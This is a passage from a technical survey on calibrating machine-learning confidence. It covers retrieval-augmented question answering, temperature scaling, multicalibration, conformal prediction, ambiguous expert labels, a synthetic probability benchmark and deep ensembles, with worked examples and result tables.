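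The order of the passages also affected calibration. With contradictory passages, Llama's average ECE was 0.525 when the correct passage came first and 0.445 when it came last. This resembles GPT-3's bias toward labels near the end of the prompt, although here the late position helped the correct answer.

### When none of the passages help

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, reached a seemingly different conclusion. When every passage was unhelpful, the models' confidence became more spread out instead of uniformly high. They asked Llama models simple factual questions in English and Qwen models simple factual questions in Chinese, usually supplying ten passages. The unhelpful passages were deliberately similar to the question in wording and meaning.

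The researchers mainly measured confidence by agreement among the model's answers. The model answered each question 16 times with some randomness, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. Semantic entropy is a related measure that groups answers by meaning. The researchers also asked the model to state its confidence. They scored both measures with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

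| Passages | English, agreement | English, stated | Chinese, agreement | Chinese, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| Ten unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| One helpful, nineteen unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

A single helpful passage greatly improved the agreement scores, and adding ten unhelpful ones made almost no difference. Without the helpful passage, the ten unhelpful ones made agreement a worse guide to accuracy than it was with no passages at all, but made stated confidence a better one. The table shows only one way of asking for stated confidence, but the results also improved in both languages with the three other ways the researchers tried.

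The choice of measure therefore explains part of the contrast with *NOVA*. A model whose answers vary over 16 attempts has low agreement, even if its stated confidence is 95% each time. Liu and colleagues collected one answer per question with no randomness, so their method could not detect this variation.

The passages explain another part of the difference in results. The main *NOVA* test always included a correct passage, and irrelevant text raised confidence that already had a good basis. Zhou, Huang and colleagues saw confidence spread out when no correct passage was present. Liu and colleagues also ran Llama without the correct passage, and the results fit this explanation. With only irrelevant passages, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.55 when the correct passage was also present. Llama's confidence apparently tended to be higher on questions it could answer from memory. With only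 contradictory passages, its ECE was 0.78, so it must have been confidently wrong most of the time.

With one helpful passage among ten, agreement was too low for most kinds of question, whereas *NOVA* found stated confidence too high with a correct passage among three. Recording both measures for the same answers would show whether the models were less certain or only expressed their certainty differently. With ten unhelpful passages, the models' answers in the agreement test were more spread out, but the models were still strongly overconfident because their accuracy on questions they normally answered well had also fallen.

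The agreement figures also leave out refusals, which unhelpful passages made much more common. Qwen2.5-7B refused 3% of questions without passages and 36% with ten unhelpful ones. It also refused 36% of the questions it could usually answer from memory, so the passages led it to withhold answers it had. With one helpful passage among the ten, it refused none.

Models given documents can also be overconfident when confidence is measured from word probabilities instead of stated percentages. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the average probability of the words in an answer. On Natural Questions, a Llama 3 model had an ECE of 0.318, and many of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

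### Three rules for using passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should respond to retrieved text:

- *Conflict Independence*: if passages contradict each other, the answer and confidence should be about the same as with no passages.
- *Noise Invariance*: removing irrelevant passages should not change the answer or the confidence.
- *Parametric Fallback*: if no passage helps, the model should answer from memory.

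Noise Invariance follows from Bayes' rule, since text that contains no evidence should not change the odds. The other two rules are harder to apply because the model has to judge the passages first. In the prompt that implements the rules, the model labels each passage by whether it suggests an answer. If exactly one does, the model follows it, even if that passage is false and contradicts what the model learned in training.

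To train models on the rules, the researchers combined correct, related, irrelevant and contradictory passages for questions from HotpotQA. Each model wrote 16 responses per question. The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or ignored the rules. From the rest, they kept the one response per question whose confidence best matched its correctness, ideally 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,945 of its own responses. The table compares fine-tuning with an ordinary prompt and a prompt that contains the rules, on a mixture of passage types. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

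| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411, 0.605 | 0.314, 0.667 | 0.266, 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366, 0.730 | 0.323, 0.697 | 0.264, 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407, 0.657 | 0.373, 0.615 | 0.311, 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437, 0.654 | 0.388, 0.571 | 0.344, 0.723 |

The prompt alone achieved between a third and two thirds of the reduction in ECE. But it lowered AUROC for three of the four models, which suggests that it reduced confidence without making it more informative about individual answers. Training improved both ECE and AUROC. Training only on the answers and confidences, without the reasoning about passages, worked less well and made calibration worse for the two DeepSeek models.

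The gains carried over to real retrieval. With Contriever, training reduced average ECE from 0.43–0.55 to 0.19–0.42, but the errors remained large for three of the four models. Accuracy on the mixed test rose by 1 to 2 points for three models and fell by about 5 for Llama.

In one published example, training improved Llama's confidence estimate but not its answer. The question asked for the home planet of Kang, an alien in *The Simpsons*. The correct passage gave Rigel VII, and two false ones gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama answered "Omicron Persei 8" with 80% confidence. Afterwards, it identified the conflict and answered "Xenon Prime" from memory, with 10% confidence. The low confidence was appropriate, but the answer was still wrong and appeared in none of the passages. In a test where one of three conflicting passages is always correct, picking one at random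 and stating 33% confidence would be just as well calibrated, and would be right a third of the time.

*CalibraRL* trains a model by rewarding right answers and penalizing both wrong answers and any mismatch between confidence and correctness. With the default settings, a wrong answer loses 1.05 points at 30% confidence and 1.41 at 90%. The reward for "I don't know" depends on how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right, which discourages the model from refusing questions it can answer. Across two models and three datasets, this training cut average expected calibration error (ECE) by 31%.

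A system can also estimate uncertainty from the retrieved passages themselves. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small network to predict how useful each passage is to a particular language model, based on whether the model answers correctly with that passage alone and whether the passage supports the answer. The highest usefulness score then determines the confidence in the final answer. On six datasets, this matched or outperformed methods that compare many sampled answers, and it required less computation. But because only the highest score counts, two contradictory passages do not lower the confidence estimate when a correct passage scores highly, although the *NOVA* experiment shows that they can easily mislead the model.

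### When the memory is out of date

Conflict Independence assumes that memory is the safer source when passages disagree. Suppose a model learned in 2024 that Ada Lind runs a company, and Omar Reyes replaced her in 2025. A user asks who runs the company, and the retriever finds a 2023 article that names Lind and a 2026 article that names Reyes. Because the articles conflict, under this rule the model answers "Lind" from memory, with the same confidence it would have had without them. That confidence may be high if its training data named her often.

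The dates would have settled the question. The 2023 article and the model's memory also probably come from the same facts, so their agreement should not count as two independent pieces of evidence for Lind.

A conflict between retrieved passages can be evidence that a fact has changed. Suppose that 5% of facts have changed since training, and that retrieved passages contradict each other for 80% of the changed facts and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 questions, 50 concern changed facts, and 40 of these produce a conflict. The other 950 questions produce 95 conflicts. If the model learned every fact correctly in training, its answers from memory are right for 95% of all questions. When the passages conflict, those answers are right for only 95 of 135 questions, or about 70%. A model that remains 95% confident in them despite the conflict is overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

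Liu and colleagues acknowledge that memory can be out of date and that contradictory passages may be correct. They present the rule as a cautious way to improve calibration, not as the best way to find the right answer, and say it does not reduce accuracy. All the contradictory passages in their tests were written to support wrong answers, so the tests cannot confirm that accuracy holds when the model's memory is outdated and the contradictory passage is correct, as in the company example.

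The trained models may handle such cases better than the rule implies. The selection of training responses favoured low confidence in wrong answers, and Llama's 10% confidence in "Xenon Prime" suggests that it learned to become less confident when it encounters a conflict. A fairer test would pair old and new articles about facts that changed after training, and check whether the models give the new answer or at least lower their confidence in the old one.

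### Retrieved text and clarifying questions

Sometimes the uncertainty lies in the question, and a model should ask what the user means. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which human annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. The models answered with and without Wikipedia passages, and another model checked whether each response asked for clarification. The table gives the percentage of responses that did, for the three models that asked most often and for the average of all ten.

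| Model | Ambiguous, no passages | Ambiguous, with passages | Clear, no passages | Clear, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.9 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Average of ten models | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Retrieved text made clarifying questions rarer for both clear and ambiguous user questions. This is an improvement for clear questions, which need no clarification. For ambiguous ones, the already tiny number of clarifying questions fell by about two thirds. The other seven models asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the questions even without passages, so their rates could not fall much. The prompt told the models to answer the question, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification, and newer models may behave differently.

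The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But a passage about the 2014 film that identifies who played Annie gives little evidence about which film the user meant, because the retriever chose it using the same ambiguous words that the model received. High confidence may be justified about who played Annie in the 2014 film, yet still be too high for an answer to the user's question.

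Su and Cardie also asked the models whether each question was ambiguous. Without passages, nine of the ten recognized more than half of the ambiguous questions, so missing the ambiguity does not fully explain their failure to ask about it. With passages, GPT-4o was more likely to call a question clear, whether or not it was. Its recognition of ambiguous questions fell from 80% to 62%, while its accuracy on clear ones rose from 38% to 64%. Five other models also recognized fewer ambiguous questions with passages, but four recognized more.

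## What calibration measures and what averages hide

Liu and colleagues lowered their models' calibration error by fine-tuning them on rules for retrieved passages. It is more common, and takes less compute, to leave the model as it is and rescale its logits. This often brings the expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero. But ECE is an average over a whole test set, so it can be low even when a small group of answers is confidently wrong. Calculating ECE also requires marking each answer right or wrong, and experts may disagree about how to mark answers to ambiguous inputs.

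### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that networks such as ResNet were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. One explanation they give is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its cross-entropy by becoming more confident. Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

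$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 concentrates them. Logits of 4 and 1 give the leading class a probability of 95%. With $T=2$ they become 2 and 0.5, and the leading class gets 82%. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps the largest one largest, so the top answer and the accuracy never change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

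To choose $T$, one runs the trained network on a validation set, labelled examples it did not train on, and picks the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy. Suppose a two-class model gives 99.9% to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the stated probability is 90%, so the fit must turn odds of 999:1 into odds of 9:1, which takes a temperature of ln 999 / ln 9, or about 3.1. The search takes a fraction of a second because the loss has a single minimum as $1/T$ varies. But if the model makes no mistakes on the validation set, the best temperature is zero, which means 100% confidence in everything. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen just because the validation set is too small.

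Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several alternatives, including *matrix scaling*, which replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Network and dataset | Before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 16.5 | 1.3 | 25.5 |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 9.2 | 1.9 | 21.1 |
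| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.5 | 1.9 | did not converge |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 4.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

For CIFAR-100, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, compared with one for temperature scaling. With only 5,000 validation images to fit them to, matrix scaling overfits badly.

### A calibration error of zero

These results all assume that the validation and test images come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a perfect score can hide a serious failure. Suppose a two-class model classifies 1,000 images, 950 with congruent context and 50 with incongruent context, and gives every answer 95% confidence.

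| Context | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 950 | 931 | 98% | −3 points |
| Incongruent | 50 | 19 | 38% | +57 points |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 0 |

All the predictions fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is exactly zero. The model is underconfident by 3 percentage points on 950 images and overconfident by 57 points on the other 50, and these errors cancel because 950 × 3 equals 50 × 57. AUROC is only 0.5, which does indicate a problem. But it would also be 0.5 if the 50 errors were spread evenly over both kinds of image, so it doesn't show that incongruent context is the cause.

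Temperature scaling cannot repair this, because it gives two images with the same logits the same new confidence. The result depends entirely on the mix of images in the validation set:

| Validation images | Fitted $T$ | New confidence | Error on congruent images | Error on incongruent images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All congruent | 0.76 | 98% | 0 | 60 points too high |
| 5% incongruent | 1.0 | 95% | 3 points too low | 57 points too high |
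| 50% incongruent | 3.9 | 68% | 30 points too low | 30 points too high |
| All incongruent | no limit | 50% | 48 points too low | 12 points too high |

With the original mix, the best temperature is 1, so the procedure changes nothing. Fitting on a validation set without incongruent images is worse, because it raises the confidence of every answer, including the wrong ones. Even a validation set of only incongruent images does not help enough, because with two classes the top answer always has at least 50% confidence, and the top answers on these images are right 38% of the time.

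The same objection applies to any correction that uses only the confidence score. *Isotonic regression*, for example, fits an increasing step function that maps old confidence to new. It is more flexible than a single temperature, but it still assigns the same value to every answer at 95%. A useful correction needs more information about the input.

### Calibration within groups

*Multicalibration* requires calibration within each of several groups, not only on average. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to protect groups of people from unfair predictions. Suppose a bank assigns every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. These predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole but far too low for the members who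 would certainly repay.

Applied to the confidence of a classifier, the definition requires that for every group $G$ on a chosen list and every confidence level $v$,

$$\bigl|\,P(\text{correct}\mid G,\ \text{confidence}=v)-v\,\bigr|\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The groups may overlap. If the list contains the congruent and the incongruent images, the model in the example fails by 57 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that one can adjust any set of predictions to be multicalibrated without making them less accurate on average, as measured by squared error. In this respect it differs from CR-CE, the training loss that penalizes background evidence and loses accuracy on ordinary images.

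Someone has to specify the groups, though, and membership must be clear from the input. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city, and it rains on eight. The forecast was too pessimistic for the two sunny days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. "Incongruent images" is a group of the same kind, because whether a context is incongruent depends on the correct answer. Nobody can sort a new photograph into this group without already knowing that answer.

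Grouping photographs by their visible background, land or water, is too coarse to show whether a classifier uses the bird. In the standard Waterbirds training set, 98.4% of the birds on land are landbirds and 85.2% of those on water are waterbirds. A classifier that ignores the bird and reports the percentage for the background as its confidence is calibrated within both groups.

A better group would be defined by the target as well as the context. One could run a second classifier on a crop of the object and group the images where it disagrees with the main classifier. Suppose they disagree on 60 of the 1,000 images and the main classifier is right on 33 of those. Multicalibration then requires a confidence of 55% for the 60 images and about 98% for the other 940, where the main classifier is right 917 times. A gap remains because either group may still contain both congruent and incongruent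 images, but anyone who checks the low-confidence answers now has far fewer to check.

Each group also needs enough labelled examples. The margin of error on accuracy is about 1 percentage point with 950 congruent images, but about 13 with 50 incongruent ones. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that halving the permitted error takes about four times as many examples for ordinary calibration or for a fixed list of groups, and about eight times as many if the list may grow as the permitted error shrinks. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that calibration within every conceivable group can't be achieved with a small sample, because it would mean predicting every case perfectly.

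*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) requires a list of features, such as a user's age and country, instead of a list of groups. It trains decision trees on these features and the model's own prediction to find regions where the prediction is too high or too low. Correcting one region can make predictions worse in another, so the method repeats the process on the corrected predictions until results on held-out data stop improving. At Meta, it reduced ECE for 86% of more than 120 models, and in live tests it did better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another; temperature scaling is the case where the added number is zero (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). For photographs, someone would still have to supply features that describe the background and the object separately.

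### Conformal prediction and average coverage

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of answers instead of a single answer with a probability. The sets come with a guarantee that they contain the correct answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The usual procedure for a classifier is as follows:

1. For each of $n$ labelled calibration examples, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
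2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, return every class whose probability is at least 1 minus the threshold.

The guarantee holds even if the model is uncalibrated or inaccurate, though a poor model produces larger sets. The new inputs must come from the same source as the calibration examples, so a context shift can break the guarantee.

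The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose the 1,000 images from the example serve as the calibration set. The model gave the correct class 95% on 950 of them, so those scores are 0.05, and the other 50 scores are 0.95. The threshold is the 901st score, which is 0.05, so every set contains only the model's top answer. On new images of the same kind, these sets contain the correct answer 95% of the time, above the promised 90%, but the rate is 98% for congruent images and 38% for incongruent ones.

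Using a separate threshold for each group makes the guarantee hold within each group. For the 50 incongruent images, the threshold is the 46th score, 0.95, and each prediction set then contains both classes. "Mouse or soap" is an appropriate answer because the model misclassifies most such images. But choosing the right threshold for a new photograph requires identifying its group from the input. Multicalibration has the same requirement.

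*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to group predictions automatically. The method compares each image with calibration images that have similar internal features and sorts the model's predictions into probably right and probably wrong. It then calibrates the probably right ones in the ordinary way and pushes the confidence of the others towards an even split over the classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this reduced the number of confidently wrong answers while keeping ECE competitive. It is less clear whether the method would catch errors caused by context. A network that relies on the scene may represent a mouse on a bathtub much as it represents soap on a bathtub. The mouse's nearest neighbours would then be photographs that the network classified correctly, and the method would sort the error into the probably right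 group.

### When experts disagree about the label

So far each image has had one correct label. Suppose instead that 100 dermatologists examine a photograph of a skin lesion, and 70 call it melanoma while 30 call it a harmless mole. Most datasets record only the majority label, "melanoma". A model that gives melanoma 100% on every lesion like this one is perfectly calibrated against those labels, but it is overconfident by 30 points as a predictor of what a randomly chosen dermatologist would say.

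Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show how majority labels mislead temperature scaling. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives melanoma. The loss against the majority label is $-\ln p$, which keeps falling until $p$ reaches 100%. The loss against the votes is

$$-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

and is lowest at $p=0.7$. If the model starts at 90%, the votes call for a temperature of 2.6, while the majority label favours a temperature as close to zero as possible. In a real dataset the clear images also influence the fit, but the ambiguous ones still pull the temperature down when they should push it up.

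A small demonstration used three clusters of generated points, two with undisputed labels and one where annotators split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against those labels, but increased it from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against individual annotators' labels.

Their main remedy is to keep the calibration method and change the labels. The table compares several versions on one network per dataset and gives ECE in percent, measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes. About 51 people labelled each small photograph in CIFAR-10H, and 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other in each ChaosNLI pair. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain images of skin lesions.

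| Correction | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI | ISIC 2019 | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 27.8 | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.3 | 10.6 | 18.7 | 22.3 |
| Temperature, shares of the vote | 1.5 | 3.2 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Temperature, one random annotator per example | 1.5 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Matrix scaling, shares of the vote | 1.3 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| Temperature, softened majority labels | 1.6 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 5.1 |

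One label from a randomly chosen annotator works as well as the full vote. Among 100 lesions like the one above, about 70 would get the label "melanoma" and 30 "mole", so the average loss is nearly the same. A single opinion per image also costs far less than a panel.

The method in the last row needs no annotator data. It measures the average probability that the model assigns to classes other than the majority label, and spreads that amount evenly over all the classes in each label. This only works if that amount roughly matches how often annotators disagree. For a second network on ISIC 2019, the method reduced ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%. More flexible corrections did not help when they used majority labels. Choosing a separate temperature for each input gave an ECE of 4.4% on CIFAR-10H, slightly worse than using a single temperature.

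The medical results are weaker evidence than the others because the dermatologists were simulated. Their disagreement depended only on the majority diagnosis, so they were equally likely to disagree about any melanoma, however typical or odd it looked. The same temperature is also still applied to clear and ambiguous images. A low ECE against the votes could therefore hide underconfidence on the clear images and overconfidence on the ambiguous ones, just as it hid the miscalibration on incongruent images in the earlier example.

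Conformal prediction can also fail when it is fitted to majority labels. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work on dermatology images in which the resulting prediction sets fell short of their target coverage by up to 10% when judged against the experts' individual labels.

Researchers disagree about whether ECE makes sense for such data. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that it does not, because ECE presupposes that each answer is right or wrong, and proposes comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of human judgements for each input. Tao and colleagues keep ECE because, they argue, it reflects what a user who sees one expert's label would experience, and they add measures that compare the full distributions. Neither approach settles whether the votes define the right answer or are only evidence of it. For a question such as whether one sentence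 follows from another, human judgement may be the only standard. But a lesion either is or is not a melanoma, and a biopsy might find melanoma in 50% or 90% of the lesions that split dermatologists 70 to 30.

Neural networks are not reliably less confident on inputs that people disagree about. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares eight image networks with human annotators on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of faces labelled by emotion. On half of the CIFAR-10H images and a third of the faces, all eight networks gave the same answer although the annotators disagreed. The CIFAR-10H figure probably overstates the problem, because one careless click among 51 people counts as disagreement, while there are only eight network predictions to compare. The rank correlations between each network's uncertainty and human disagreement are more informative. They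 were weak to moderate, from 0.24 to 0.55. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025) also finds weak agreement between human and model uncertainty on three image datasets, and reports that training on human vote shares can improve calibration without reducing accuracy.

### A benchmark with known probabilities

Even 51 votes give only an estimate of the right probability. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimation by drawing its test cases from invented worlds. In one of them, a model reads a short memo about a scientific paper and gives the probability that a conference will accept it. Eight factors, such as novelty, technical validity and clarity, each have a level of 0, 1 or 2. The paper's score is a weighted sum of these levels, plus small bonuses for certain combinations. The total is this score plus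 a random adjustment between −5 and 5, which represents the unpredictability of reviewers and never appears in the memo. The conference accepts the paper if the total is at least 11.5, unless the paper has a serious technical flaw.

One of the published memos describes a theoretical paper with a sound argument and good evidence, but little novelty and a topic of narrow interest. The published weights give the paper a score of 12.0, so it passes unless the adjustment is negative. The adjustment is zero or positive 86% of the time, so the probability of acceptance is exactly 86%, and studying the memo further could not justify a different figure.

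The researchers remove information from the memos to create ambiguity. Without the sentence about novelty, a predictor has to average over the levels of novelty the paper might have. The table shows how this changes the probability in the example. The second and third probabilities were calculated from the published rules. The table also gives the *Bayes error*, the error rate of the best possible predictor, averaged over all papers.

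| What the memo reveals | Example paper: chance of acceptance | All papers: Bayes error | All papers: average entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight factors | 86% | 3.4% | 0.17 |
| All except novelty | 93% | 9.1% | 0.28 |
| All except novelty and technical validity | 80% | 10.9% | 0.36 |

Hiding the novelty makes this paper look better and raises the justified confidence, because most papers are at least as novel. Across all papers, however, hiding it nearly triples the unavoidable errors. Each of the three percentages for the example paper is correct for its memo, just as 50% is correct for the grey oval without the desk and 95% is correct with it.

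The conference accepts 24.1% of all papers. A model that ignores the memos and always answers 24.1% is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, like the earlier model that gave 76% to every answer. It gives the same probability to the example paper, for which the right figure is 86%, and to a paper with almost no chance. Dai and colleagues therefore compare each probability with the exact one using KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two are and is zero for a perfect model. With novelty hidden, the published entropies imply a score of about 0.36 for always answering 24.1%.

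GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, scored 0.199 with no examples of past decisions and 0.411 with 50 of them in the prompt, which is worse than a constant forecast of 24.1% would have scored. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI built to return a probability instead of text, improved from 0.248 to 0.203 with the examples. More examples helped both models in a second world, where they predicted whether companies would default on their debts. In a third, where they judged whether an AI worker had hidden a secret letter in a file name, Jev's score barely changed and Luna again did best without examples.

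In a broader comparison, 16 models each received 25 examples. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the most accurate probabilities for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did for the other two worlds. Eight of the 16 were *decision models* like Jev, which return a probability directly and cost much less to run. They made up ten of the 14 cases where no other model was both cheaper and more accurate. The memos come from fixed templates and the worlds are simple, so the ranking may not hold for real decisions.

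Dai and colleagues also used the known probabilities to test two standard ways of estimating the Bayes error from labelled data, both of which look at whether similar cases have the same label. In peer review and credit risk, the estimates were often too high, even with 4,000 cases. On a real dataset, where nobody knows the true value, an overestimate could make a model's avoidable errors look like unavoidable ambiguity.

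Estimates of multicalibration error had a similar bias. The exact probabilities have zero error by definition, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size. The measure takes the largest gap over many combinations of group and confidence level, 540 of them in peer review, and in a finite sample some gap is always above zero by chance. A small estimated error therefore doesn't prove that a model neglects a group. For a single group chosen in advance, it is easy to check how large a gap chance could explain. If 95% were the right confidence for the 50 incongruent images, accuracy on them would usually fall within about 6 points of 95%, so a gap of 57 points is far too large to be due to chance.

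## Separating ambiguity from lack of knowledge in classifiers

A classifier can give a calibrated probability of 50% either because the object in a photograph is ambiguous or because the classifier never learned to recognize it. The usual way to tell which is to train several networks and see whether they agree. This works if networks that lack knowledge make different guesses. But if they all learned to call any bird in a forest a landbird, they will wrongly agree that a duck in a forest is a landbird.

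### Several networks instead of one

A *deep ensemble* is a group of networks, typically five to ten, with the same design and training data. Each network starts from different random weights and goes through the training examples in a different order, so the trained networks differ somewhat. The ensemble's prediction $\bar p$ is the average of the members' probabilities.

The entropy of this average measures the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two parts. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the version for $M$ members with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$:

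$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members' predictions, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the average KL divergence between each member's prediction and the ensemble's, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities. It equals the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of member, which is the average amount one would learn about the answer by finding out which member to believe.

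The table shows the split, in bits, for four members that choose between "mouse" and "soap".

| Members' probabilities of "mouse" | Total entropy | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

An ensemble that reports only its average gives 50% in each of the first two rows. *JUCAL* compares these cases to a patient consulting several doctors. If every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, the symptoms may be ambiguous. If the doctors confidently contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and more expertise could help.

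### When all the members rely on the same cue

The last row of the table could describe a blurred mouse beside a keyboard, which the ensemble members correctly identify from the desk around it. It could also describe a sharp image of a bar of soap on a desk, which every member mistakes for a mouse because it learned that small objects on desks are mice. Total entropy, average entropy and mutual information are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish the two.

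Members are likely to share such a cue because, although they differ in their starting weights and the order of their training examples, they all train on the same pairings of objects and scenes. If using the background is the easiest way for one network to lower its loss, it is probably the easiest way for the others too. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes the same point about networks used in place of engineering simulations, where members that converge to similar solutions give low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

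In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted handwritten digits from 1 to 9 into three classes and added a cue that indicated the correct class, either a colour over the whole image or a single coloured pixel. They varied the share of training images with the cue from 50% to 100%, then tested ensembles of three networks on zeros, which belong to none of the classes. After training with a strong colour cue, the networks gave confident but conflicting answers for most zeros, and mutual information was close to its maximum. Without a cue, few zeros caused full disagreement.

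This looks encouraging for ensembles, but the zeros were original images, apparently with no added colour, so they show what happens when a familiar cue disappears. A photograph of a duck in a forest contains a cue that points to the wrong class, so members that depend on it should agree. The published results also cover only the least confident fifth of the predictions. When every training image contained the single-pixel cue, the members disagreed at first and later began to agree again. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that all members can settle on the same shortcut without disagreeing.

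Waterbirds provides indirect evidence that this happens with real photographs. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) tested a five-member ensemble on a test set that resembled the training data and on a shifted one. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 85.0%, and ECE rose from 3.1% to 14.9%. These calibration errors nearly equal the error rates of 3.0% and 15.0%, as would happen if the ensemble gave almost every answer a confidence close to 100%. If that confidence came from the averaged probabilities, the members must have agreed on most of the ensemble's mistakes, because one member predicting a different class would have lowered the average to about 80%.

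Ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links, behave similarly. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that members with different weights computed nearly the same function. The members still agreed when the inputs shifted and errors increased, and using an ensemble lowered the loss on those inputs by less than 3%.

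None of these studies reports how individual ensemble members classify clear objects in misleading scenes. The claim that an ensemble misses a shared cue therefore rests on argument and indirect evidence. A simple test would be to train five networks on Waterbirds and compare the mutual information for birds they misclassify on the wrong background with that for birds they classify correctly on the usual one.

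One response is to force the members of an ensemble to differ. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains them to fit the training data but disagree on images from another source. If one member uses the background, training pushes another to use the bird. In the Waterbirds experiment, the researchers chose the training settings with a validation set in which half of the birds had mismatched backgrounds, so they already had images that exposed the problem.

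Choi and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation because it uses only one network. They train it as usual and collect its mistakes on a labelled validation set. They then continue training, pushing the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on those mistakes while keeping the ordinary loss on everything else. On three of four datasets, the resulting confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than a five-member ensemble's did. The method should lower confidence for ducks in forests, but only if the validation set includes similar mistakes.

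### A second prediction without the context

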